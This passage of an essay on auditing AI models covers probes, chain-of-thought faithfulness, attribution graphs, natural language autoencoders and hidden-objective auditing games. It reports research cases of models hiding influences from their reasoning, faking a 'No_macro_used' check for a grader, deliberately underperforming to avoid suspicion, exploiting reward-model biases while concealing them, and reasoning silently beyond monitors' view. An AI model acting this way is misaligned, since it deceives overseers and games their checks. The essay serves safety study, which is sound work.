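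Their other example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". Spanish requires a gender, so the masculine form is a valid translation. The model may have chosen it as a grammatical default or because it associates doctors with men. Suppose that every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor, and that researchers find a neuron that causes the masculine "el". The neuron could represent "doctor" or "male", and no sentence like those in the training data can distinguish the two. If it represents "male", its role in choosing "el" isn't evidence of bias.

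To settle the matter, researchers need sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs. Examining the model's internals can help them choose which inputs to test, but they still need new inputs. In a hypothetical case from Lee and colleagues, a tester who had never thought of gender bias finds that the model's representations of gender and profession overlap, then writes sentences that separate the two.

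They also say their argument depends on better methods. An interpretation should make claims that a test could refute, give the same findings when repeated, and correctly predict behaviour on new inputs. They assess sparse autoencoders, probes, attention maps, and models built around concepts chosen by experts, and find that none currently meets all three standards. They cite a sparse autoencoder feature for refusing requests that was found in chat conversations but did not generalise to ordinary web text. A tester who relied on it outside chats could have mistaken a failure of the feature for a change in the model.

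### Inputs processed in an unusual way

Probes need labelled examples of the failure they are meant to detect. Anomaly detection avoids this by learning only what normal processing looks like. Researchers record activations on inputs they trust, then flag any new input whose activations are too different. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

distance² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the new activation vector, μ is the average on trusted inputs and Σ describes how the trusted activations vary. In a direction where activations have a standard deviation of 10, a shift of 5 adds only 0.25 to the squared distance. Where the standard deviation is 1, the same shift adds 25.

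The method is appealing because testers may never encounter a trigger like Srivastava's. A monitor might flag such a trigger the first time a user sends it, provided the trigger makes the model's processing look different.

The results so far are uneven. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested several detectors on model organisms that behave differently in certain contexts. On a language-inference task, one detector had an AUROC of 0.81 for a Mistral model but only 0.57 for a Meta model. Many of the other scores were between 0.50 and 0.57. The Mahalanobis distance reached 0.73 at the best layer of the Mistral model but averaged 0.55 across layers. The average is probably the fairer guide, because someone looking for an unknown failure would have no labelled cases to help them find the best layer.

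An unusual input may be harmless. A question in a rare dialect could look more anomalous than a familiar question that the model answers with a common misconception.

### Errors the model does not register

A probe can detect only what a model represents. If the model processes a false statement the same way as a true one, its activations contain nothing that marks the statement as false. An anomaly detector would also miss the false statement, because the processing looks normal.

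*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) illustrates this with Barack Obama. A model that associates Obama with Chicago may correctly complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago". It may also use that association to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is wrong. For an obscure person it has learned nothing about, it may guess a city, which involves a different internal process.

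To distinguish the two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the person's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. A large change meant the error came from something the model associated with the name. In Llama-3-8B, detectors separated correct answers from guesses with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93, but the AUROCs for separating correct answers from errors of association were only 0.48 to 0.69. Some of the similarity between errors of association and correct answers comes from the sorting method, which selects errors that depend on the name, as correct answers do. But Cheang and colleagues found the same similarity in parts of the model they had not used for sorting.

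This limits how reassuring a probe can be. Let c be the share of errors that look exactly like correct answers inside the model, and f the rate at which the probe flags correct answers. Even if the probe catches every other error,

P(no flag | error) / P(no flag | correct) = c(1 − f)/(1 − f) = c.

About 16% of the errors in Cheang and colleagues' data came from associations. If detectors can't catch these errors, the absence of a flag can reduce the odds of an error by at most a factor of six. For the best-known subjects the share was about 29%, which lowers the limit to about 3.5. These limits are slightly too low, because some detectors did slightly better than chance on such errors. Asking the question again may not help either, because a model can repeat the same error each time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines such repeated errors and suggests that common misconceptions in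 the training data may cause them.

In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) tested more directly whether probes track correctness or the model's judgement of its own answer. The two usually agree, so Lu selected cases where they conflict. A model might answer that 14 × 14 is 197 and then judge this answer correct, or give the right answer and then reject it. Lu's probe was the direction from the average activations for wrong answers to the average for right ones.

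If a probe tracked correctness, it should score right answers that the model rejects above wrong answers that it accepts. Lu applied probes built on maths questions to questions about films, and the reverse, in four models with up to 14 billion parameters. In all eight tests, the probe tended to score the accepted wrong answers higher, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87 for this reversed ranking. When Lu separated the model's judgement from correctness, the direction for judgement transferred between subjects in every test, while the direction for correctness transferred in none.

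Lu's tests used deliberately hard cases and only simple linear probes. A probe that follows the model's judgement will still be useful when that judgement is good. But the tests show why success on new subjects isn't enough to establish that a probe detects truth.

Two methods partly get around this limit. First, a probe can learn which types of question the model tends to get wrong, even if the model doesn't represent a particular answer as wrong. Because the probe learns this from past errors, it may not apply to new types of question. Second, another model with different knowledge can read the answer. Obeso and colleagues found that probes on larger models were generally better at checking other models' answers, perhaps because the larger models know more. But a second model won't help if both models learned the same misconception.

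### When a record of good results is enough

People trust many devices without understanding them. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of aircraft collision avoidance, and Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, adds electrocardiogram machines and pacemakers. Heart patients may check their pulse after receiving a pacemaker, but they gradually stop as it keeps working. Shen concludes that being able to run a system and observe its behaviour is necessary and sufficient for trust, while seeing its internals is neither.

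Explanations can even do harm, and Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, cite evidence that they sometimes increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. They want regulators to put more weight on validation, meaning checks before and after release that outputs are reliable. A validated diagnostic tool can deserve trust even if nobody can explain its diagnoses. They add that this shouldn't excuse opacity where explanations are practical.

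I think this view is right for a device with a narrow job and a steady supply of checkable results.

According to Shen, people can measure reliability directly when they can collect plenty of examples from the intended use and define success clearly. Otherwise, as is usual with a general-purpose model, they have the harder task of inferring reliability from behaviour elsewhere.

Internal evidence is most useful when outcomes arrive late. A forecast about next year's election can't be graded today, but a probe on the model's internals can be trained on older forecasts whose outcomes are known, then applied to new ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared such a probe with the probabilities stated by an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model. On 3,020 forecasts, the stated probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of 9.3 percentage points, compared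 with 4.4 for the probe's estimates. The model was overconfident when it gave probabilities above 50%, and the probe largely corrected this.

Even a long record without failures can't rule out rare ones. A probe might catch a failure that isn't in the record, but developers need examples of that failure, or of something similar, to find out whether the probe would catch it.

The hardest case is an output that nobody can grade, such as a long technical argument beyond the reviewers' expertise. Developers have no labels for training a probe on such outputs, so they have to train it on easier questions and hope it transfers. Lu's results suggest that the probe may then measure the model's opinion of its own answer, which is what the reviewers wanted to check.

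### Whether running a model is the best way to predict it

*The limited upside of interpretability*, an online essay, argues that studying a complex agent's internals will rarely predict its behaviour better than running it. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every moment, but ecologists generally can't predict how an ecosystem will respond to an invasive species this way, because each change affects what happens next. The essay calls such systems computationally irreducible, meaning that no simplified model can skip the intermediate steps. It says an advanced AI agent and its environment will plausibly be irreducible too, so the most efficient way to predict the agent is to run it in that exact environment.

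The essay allows that limited, coarse predictions may still be possible. A commenter replied that these could be the important ones. Nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, without running it, but someone who knew roughly how it worked could predict that it would win. Many safety claims are similarly coarse. For example, a developer wants to know whether the code reviewer will approve a security hole, and doesn't need to predict how it will word the review.

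Some internal findings have predicted success or failure before the model produced an answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes did this for factual questions from new datasets. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), which is closer to what testers need, reports that a model's use of the same circuits for different arithmetic formats predicts whether its ability carries over from one format to another. A tester could use such a finding to look for failures in a format that the original test left out. However, the finding gives only a statistical expectation, not a proof about the model's accuracy.

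The failures of prediction also partly fit the essay's argument. Probes that read only the question work better for factual recall than for mathematics, where the result depends on steps the model has yet to take. An agent's result also depends on how its environment responds. One detector that Li and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.93 for errors in Llama-3.1-8B's tool calls, compared with 0.83 for a measure based on token probabilities. But the model only had to produce the right calls, and success at that is much easier to predict than the outcome of a long run in which each result changes what the agent does next.

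Running the agent in its exact environment may not be an option either, if the environment doesn't exist yet or a single failure there would be a disaster. In reply to the commenter, the essay's author recommends making such trials safer by isolating the agent, as laboratories do with dangerous viruses. But isolation also makes the environment less like the real one, and the agent may notice the difference.

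## Checking reasoning

There are 8,100 ways to add two two-digit numbers, and a tester who looks only at answers has to check them one at a time. Someone who watches a child do column addition only needs to check that the child knows the 100 sums of single digits and carries correctly. If so, the child will get all 8,100 answers right, as well as sums of much longer numbers that the child has never tried. Checking a model's reasoning could similarly cover untested inputs.

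This works only if the model uses the same procedure on the untested inputs. A child might add short numbers properly and guess at long ones. Let q be the share of inputs on which the model does something other than the procedure that the auditor examined, and let e be the share on which it uses that procedure and gets a wrong answer. Then

failure rate ≤ q + e.

For correct column addition, e is zero, but the auditor still needs evidence about q. Reading a random sample of the model's reasoning can bound q, but grading the same number of answers bounds the failure rate directly and just as tightly. If all 300 transcripts in a sample contain the approved procedure, the rule of three puts q below about 1%, and 300 correct answers would have put the failure rate below the same figure. Reading the reasoning is more useful when nobody can grade the answers, or when the check is practical to run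 on every input during use.

### Whether the answer follows the written reasoning

A model's chain of thought is the easiest part of its reasoning to check. On a long problem, the model may need to write down intermediate results because it does only a limited amount of computation per token, in which case the text is part of how it reaches the answer. On an easier problem, it may compute the answer internally and write a justification that had no influence on it.

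Researchers test for this by asking a question with and without a hint to the answer, picking out the cases where the hint changed the model's answer, and counting how often the chain of thought mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used hints such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. Among the cases where the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Both models are now old, and the percentages may differ for current ones.

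Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) give a newer example in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, and it always gave one. When they added a formula rewarding even numbers to the developer's instructions, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. However, the effect depends on small details of the prompt, and it did not seem to reproduce on the version of the model available to outside developers.

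Another test is to alter a written step. If someone changes "8 × 7 = 56" to "8 × 7 = 54" partway through a solution and the final answer shifts to match, the answer depends on the text. If the answer stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the text or silently corrected the mistake. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short and inserted mistakes. How much the answers depended on the text varied greatly between tasks, and on most tasks larger models' answers depended on it less.

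A model's written reasoning does influence some of its behaviour. When Apollo and OpenAI deleted or inserted passages about being tested, the rate of covert misbehaviour changed. But a written step can affect the answer even if the text omits something equally important, so an auditor needs to know both whether the written reasoning affects the answer and whether it is complete.

A model can also fail to follow its own correct working, so an auditor who reads only the calculations can miss the wrong answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe runs in which Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated that the answer was 24 but gave 48. Anthropic's researchers had suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with wrong answers.

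### Hard problems with no written working

The argument that a model needs its chain of thought gets weaker as models learn to do more without it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

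According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, not how long the model took.

AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but they had trouble doing it consistently over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI gave no figure for how often anything similar happens in ordinary use.

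Other researchers have measured the same ability over a longer period. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff worry that developers couldn't easily understand the motives of a model that reasons mostly without text, and that its reasoning might drift away from human patterns of thought. Their article is based on a paper by Gould, Ward and colleagues, who tested models on more than 30,000 questions. According to PulseAugur's brief summary, *Frontier AI models show rapid growth in internal reasoning capabilities*, the length of task that models complete half the time without a chain of thought has doubled every year for six years. GPT-5.5 reached a little over 3 minutes, and the researchers projected 25 minutes by 2030. AISI's figure of 40 minutes already exceeds that projection, but it covers only maths problems, so the two may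 not be comparable.

What causes the growth? At OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked at several stages of development. Models reasoned better without a chain of thought when their base model (the model before any training as an assistant) had a lower perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

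perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gives every such token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight options. Some changes to the network's architecture also helped. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and training on text written by other models had a different effect and could increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. Wang, Low and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for how well people can oversee a model through its chain of thought, but they expect such oversight to get harder as models improve.

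If they are right, this will be hard to avoid, because lowering perplexity is one of the main ways to make a better model. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation and asks all leading developers to report it for their own models. The post also mentions a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that can do more computation before it writes anything because it passes its activations through the same layers several times.

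A model that can reason silently may not always do so, and many chains of thought are probably still accurate accounts. But the possibility of silent reasoning makes a chain of thought with no visible flaws weaker evidence that the reasoning was sound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader spots unsound reasoning 90% of the time when the model writes it down, and never objects to sound reasoning. If the model writes down everything, a transcript that draws no objection lowers the probability of unsound reasoning from 50% to 9%. If the model writes down only half of its unsound reasoning, the reader spots 45% of it, and a transcript that draws no objection lowers the probability only to 35%.

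### Tracing one answer through the network

A model's written reasoning may be incomplete, so researchers can also examine the computation itself. An attribution graph is a diagram of how parts of a network contributed to one answer. To make one, researchers first train a substitute for some of the network's components. The substitute resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts those components' outputs, using a small number of active features that people can try to interpret. The researchers then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and discard the weak links.

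In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered Austin. A model could get this right by having seen "Dallas" and "Austin" together many times, or by first working out that Dallas is in Texas. The model seems to have used both routes. In the graph, "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and "capital" activated features that push the model towards naming a capital. Together these activated features that promote "Austin". The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

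To check the middle step, the researchers then suppressed the Texas features and inserted California features recorded on a prompt about Oakland. The model answered Sacramento. When they inserted features for the Byzantine Empire instead, it answered Constantinople. Neither swap should have worked if the model had relied only on the association between Dallas and Austin. The swaps are also some evidence that the procedure is general, because the later steps worked with a state and an empire that the original prompt never mentioned. They don't show whether the model uses this procedure for towns it barely knows.

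Lindsey and colleagues found that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Even in those cases, they think they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. An auditor relying on this method therefore couldn't tell, for most prompts, which procedure the model had used.

One problem is that the substitute is inaccurate. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the original components of a smaller model with a substitute, which predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. To make a graph add up to the real model's activations, researchers add error terms for whatever the features miss, and nobody can interpret these terms. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can trace information that moved from "Dallas"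 to the end of the sentence but doesn't explain why the model attended to "Dallas".

Despite these gaps, a graph can contradict what a model writes about itself. Lindsey and colleagues asked the same model to add 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum at about 92. Another worked like a lookup table, matching final digits of 6 and 9 to a sum ending in 5. Together, these results give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. That method is sound, but the graph contains no sign that the model used it. Presumably the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations but learned to add in some other way. An auditor who relied on the model's explanation would have approved the wrong procedure.

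The lookup feature was also active outside arithmetic problems, for example when the model worked out the year of a journal volume from the volume's number. Researchers need this kind of evidence to support claims about untested inputs, since it connects one mechanism with several uses, but they have to gather it feature by feature.

### Turning activations into text

Reading attribution graphs takes work by experts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary sentences. The method starts with copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a short explanation of it. Another, the reconstructor, produces an approximation of the original activation from the explanation alone. If the explanation leaves out something important, the reconstruction should be poor.

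Untrained copies write nonsense, because they have never had an activation as input. So the researchers first train them on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of ordinary text. After that, the verbaliser tries several explanations for each activation, and reinforcement learning favours those that allow a closer reconstruction, while the reconstructor learns from the same examples. The researchers score the pair by

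fraction of variance explained = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared error of always guessing the average activation),

with both errors averaged over many activations. The first stage reaches about 0.3 to 0.4 and the finished autoencoders 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the reconstruction has 30% of the error that guessing the average would give.

Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. It once replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, and still did so when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The explanations referred to Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model would later use and rarely mentioned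 others. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

This is probably the best result for the method, because the explanations led to a checkable prediction about something outside the model. However, testers had already seen the odd behaviour, so the autoencoder helped explain a known failure, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

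In a second case, a user gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. According to the explanations, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that figure. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for "ends in 91", from the earlier calculation, influenced the answer more than features for "ends in 92", from the tool.

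The model would have passed a test that graded only the number. But the same procedure would be dangerous if the tool were, say, a measuring instrument that gave a surprising but correct reading. The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model wrote the answer, so the researchers think the model noticed the discrepancy then and had not planned to deceive anyone.

In a separate audit, Claude Mythos Preview had to write a program without using macros (shortcuts that expand into longer code). It used one anyway and added a line that set "No_macro_used" to true. The explanations described this as a way to mislead a grader, but the model's written output did not mention misleading a grader.

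Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports signs of unstated awareness of being tested. These signs appeared in 16% of runs on a test of destructive coding, in which Opus 4.6 never mentioned a test, and on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but in less than 1% of real conversations. These rates are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how strongly the model believed it was being tested. The researchers read 50 tokens per transcript and counted the transcript if any showed awareness, so the rates depend on how many tokens they read. On a blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model openly stated.

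### How well the explanations help an auditor

Researchers can test an explanation by editing it. Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit", and the explanation at the line break already mentioned rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although some lines were garbled. The researchers put the success rate at roughly half.

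Inserting the idea of a mouse might just make the word "mouse" more likely. The experiment with odd and even numbers avoids this problem. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did when steered in a random direction. Since the edit didn't mention a number, the explanation had apparently captured something the model used to choose one.

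For a more demanding test, the researchers used a model organism, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained in earlier work on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, which score answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because, according to the study, reward models give such recipes higher scores. Another AI model, acting as the auditor, had to discover the motive behind these habits.

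According to Anthropic, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and no access to the training data, compared with under 3% with other tools, including a sparse autoencoder. The text used to train the natural language autoencoder contained none of the incriminating documents. But the auditor still missed the motive at least 85% of the time, even though it knew there was something to find.

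The result also depended on which layer the researchers read. They used activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for this motive. When autoencoders were trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through, their output included particular biases but never the idea that connected them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have no earlier work to suggest the right layer. The method mainly helped auditors connect the model's odd habits with a motive, and it did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

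### Why a readable explanation may be wrong

The explanations contain many false statements. The one for the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were more often right than statements about details. For instance, an explanation might correctly identify a text as Korean history but name a chronicle that the text never mentions. They also found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

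Anyone can easily catch a false statement about the text by checking it against the text. Auditors want statements about what the model intends, which can't be checked this way. The researchers based their rules of thumb entirely on claims about the text, so the rules may not hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

Reconstruction gives only limited protection against false or unreadable explanations. Deleting a true claim from an explanation usually hurts the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to judge single claims. The two copies could also, in principle, develop a private code, in which the wording carries information that a human reader can't see. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so there is little sign of a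 code so far. However, some early runs without the first stage of training began to produce garbled text while their scores rose, so the score alone doesn't keep the explanations readable.

For the first stage of training, the researchers asked Opus 4.5 to write summaries as if describing what a language model was "thinking about" at that point in the text. They acknowledge that this "leads the witness" and adds unknown biases. An explanation may therefore read like a train of thought partly because the verbaliser learned that style from the summaries. The verbaliser is also a full language model, so it can add its own inferences, which a linear probe has much less capacity to do. Given an activation that contains "a shutdown" and "an engineer's affair", the verbaliser might add the suspicion of a test itself, because that is a sensible thing to suspect.

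Some information may never reach the explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model with a planted backdoor can't put its trigger into words, even where other methods can detect it. More fundamentally, an explanation describes what an activation contains at one point, but not the algorithm that produced the activation or the one that will use it next. In the rigged-tool case, the explanations suggested a procedure, and the researchers needed an attribution graph to check it. They recommend using the autoencoder first to generate hypotheses, then testing those with other methods. This is sensible, but the check then has the limits of those other methods. Attribution graphs, for example, yield no clear account for many prompts.

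Checking that the model uses the approved procedure on untested inputs takes a lot of compute. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so covering a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. The researchers consider it impractical to read every token of transcripts much longer than that, and agents often produce longer ones. An auditor can examine selected passages from selected runs, and so has to estimate q, the share of inputs on which the model doesn't use the approved procedure, from a sample.

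## Checking goals

The code reviewer from the earlier examples could reason soundly about thousands of programs while aiming to get a particular flawed program accepted. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026), Seth and Sankarapu argue that AI laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a system has no such hidden aims. They add that tests of outputs can't supply this evidence and that interpretability isn't mature enough to supply it alone. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to look for, since "goal" can mean at least three different things.

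### What a goal in a network could be

A thermostat set to 20 degrees has a stored setting that controls the heating, regularly returns the room to 20 degrees after someone opens a window, and displays "20". In a working thermostat all three agree, but the display could be wrong, or a strong draught could keep the room at 17. A language model's stored representation, regular result and stated aim may also disagree, and an auditor has to check each of them differently.

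To find a stored goal, researchers look for a representation of an outcome in the model's activations, then change it and see whether the model's behaviour shifts. They need the second step because a model can represent an outcome without pursuing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a case involving Claude Fable 5 and its grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training. Probes showed that the model represented tasks where cheating was easy differently from tasks where it was hard. When Anthropic's researchers steered against the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. The representation therefore influenced the model's behaviour, but this doesn't establish that pleasing the grader was its goal, because a model may need to represent the grader simply to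 understand a task.

A system can also consistently produce a result without representing it. For example, a model can consistently earn reward without any internal concept of reward. To check for a goal in this sense, testers vary the situation until the candidate goals lead to different actions. Højmark and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, but the agent learned to run to the right. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, both goals produce the same behaviour, so a tester has to move the coin to tell them apart.

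Stated goals are the easiest to collect, because an auditor can ask the model or read its chain of thought. Claude Mythos Preview once gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". But an auditor also has to check whether what a model writes predicts what it does. In tests of two versions of o3, Højmark and colleagues found written reasoning about graders in 30% to 32% of runs and actions aimed at graders in 39% to 42%. At least some of those actions therefore came without written reasoning about graders.

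A consistent result would be enough to support the claim that the reviewer won't approve security holes, if it held in every situation that matters. Evidence of a stored goal is valuable mainly because it might predict what the reviewer will do in situations nobody has tested.

### Looking at what training exercised

Christiano's 2018 case for transparency depends on a distinction between benign and malign failures. If the reviewer misses a fault because it lacks skill in an unfamiliar programming language, the failure is benign, and no part of the network has to do anything clever to produce it. Recognising a serious fault, hiding it and writing a convincing report would be a malign failure, and would take considerable skill.

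The argument for hope concerns malign failures, which require intelligence. Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps to improve its results on the training data. A part of the network that almost never does anything on that data gets no useful adjustments, so it can't become intelligent. A malign failure must therefore run through parts that were active in training, but under different conditions. Christiano infers that the model must in some sense be testing for those conditions during training. Researchers could then look for the test in the model's activations on its finite training data instead of searching all possible inputs.

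Christiano compares this to aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans solve every problem, so the aliens might conclude from this behaviour that the humans always will. But if the aliens could look inside the humans' heads, they might find that the humans work only because they believe they will die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they saw a chance to escape.

Hubinger and colleagues' models, for example, wrote safe or unsafe code depending on the year in the prompt. Such a model presumably has to check the year every time, so the check should leave a trace in the activations even when the prompt is harmless. An auditor who found that trace could ask why the model checks the year when writing code.

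But those researchers had trained the models on both years. A model might instead encounter a new situation and only then work out a reason to misbehave. In that case, researchers would find no earlier test of that condition in its training data. Christiano called the argument extremely subtle and warned that it is easy to go wrong without more precision.

### Deception without a deceptive part

The alignment researcher Nate Soares argues that deception could arise through this kind of improvisation. Deceiving people is often useful for getting things done. A system that is good at discovering and using helpful facts about the world will tend to discover this one, even if no part of the system exists for deceiving people.

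Soares illustrates this with a story, while admitting that its details are implausible. An AI sends instructions for experiments to a laboratory, and its developers have trained it to suppress any thought that leads towards deception. The AI notices that long instructions cause delays. This is because people review them, but the AI can't think about that, since such thoughts are a step towards deception. So it tries a general technique that has worked on other problems, translating the situation into an abstract network of points and connections and searching for a solution there. The solution is to send a dozen or so small requests first, then the long one on a particular weekday. Some of the numbers in the network represent how carefully each operator checks the AI's work, so the AI has found a way around its reviewers without having a thought that its training would suppress.

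Developers could train the AI not to combine techniques in new ways, but that would remove much of what makes it capable. Soares doesn't consider the problem impossible. One solution is to build an AI with aims that deception wouldn't actually help it achieve. Another is to make sure it never combines its techniques in this way, which would require understanding its thinking much better than anyone does now.

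Christiano and Soares agree more than they seem to, because in both arguments harmful behaviour comes from abilities that training has exercised for ordinary purposes. An auditor who examined the laboratory AI on its training data could find its techniques, but not the plan, which exists only once the AI combines them. If a model has 50 general techniques and a plan uses five of them in order, there are 50⁵, or about 310 million, possible plans. An auditor might study 50 techniques, but studying all their combinations would again be exhaustive testing, applied to the model's internals.

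The laboratory AI is trying to get its experiments done, as its developers intended, and has no hidden goal. An auditor who could read its goal perfectly would therefore approve it.

Christiano's argument therefore seems strongest for a lasting hidden motive, or for a trigger that the model checks regularly. It helps less with deception that a model works out on the spot, because the auditor would have to read the plan as it forms, in whatever format the model uses. How often each case occurs is an empirical question that Soares's thought experiment can't settle. The rigged-tool case from Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model apparently hadn't planned its deception, is a mild real example of on-the-spot deception.

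### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Researchers can measure how well auditors find goals by playing an auditing game. One group trains a model to have a hidden property, and a second group tries to find out what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with the model described earlier, which secretly exploits invented biases of reward models.

Four teams investigated the model, using between them behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. This suggests that data access mattered, but four teams are very few. Even if access had made no difference, there would have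 been a one-in-four chance that the one team to fail was the one without data.

Seth and Sankarapu present the game as evidence for interpretability, since teams with interpretability tools did better than the team without data. That comparison can't show what the tools contributed, because the teams with tools also had the data. The data was also unusually revealing, because an auditor who found one of the documents about the biases had found much of the answer. If a goal arose by accident in training, there might be no document about it.

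People can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played it many times. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. Single agents tended to fixate on their first ideas. Running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. The researchers had used this game to develop the agents, so the rates may not carry over to other models. A later auditor that used natural language autoencoders but had no access to the training data reached a similar rate to the single agents, so interpretability tools can sometimes make up for missing data, at least with this model.

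Asking the model directly does not seem to work. Anthropic repeated the training on Llama-3.3-70B and released the result for other researchers to study. When researchers questioned this replica for *Split Personality Training* (2026), it admitted to exploiting the biases 0% of the time. It also hid its objective from automated attempts to elicit it, according to *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism*.

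### Internal tools against better prompts

One model with one objective is a narrow basis for comparing methods. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These range from flattering the user, which appears in many answers, to rarer behaviours such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy. There are four models for each behaviour, because the researchers planted it with either example conversations or documents describing it, and then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess.

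The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tools. It could chat with the model in every attempt, whichever tools it had. After investigating, it made ten guesses about what was hidden, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the auditor had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Messages the model wrote in the user's role | 53.2% |
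| Answers whose opening words the auditor's tool chose | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
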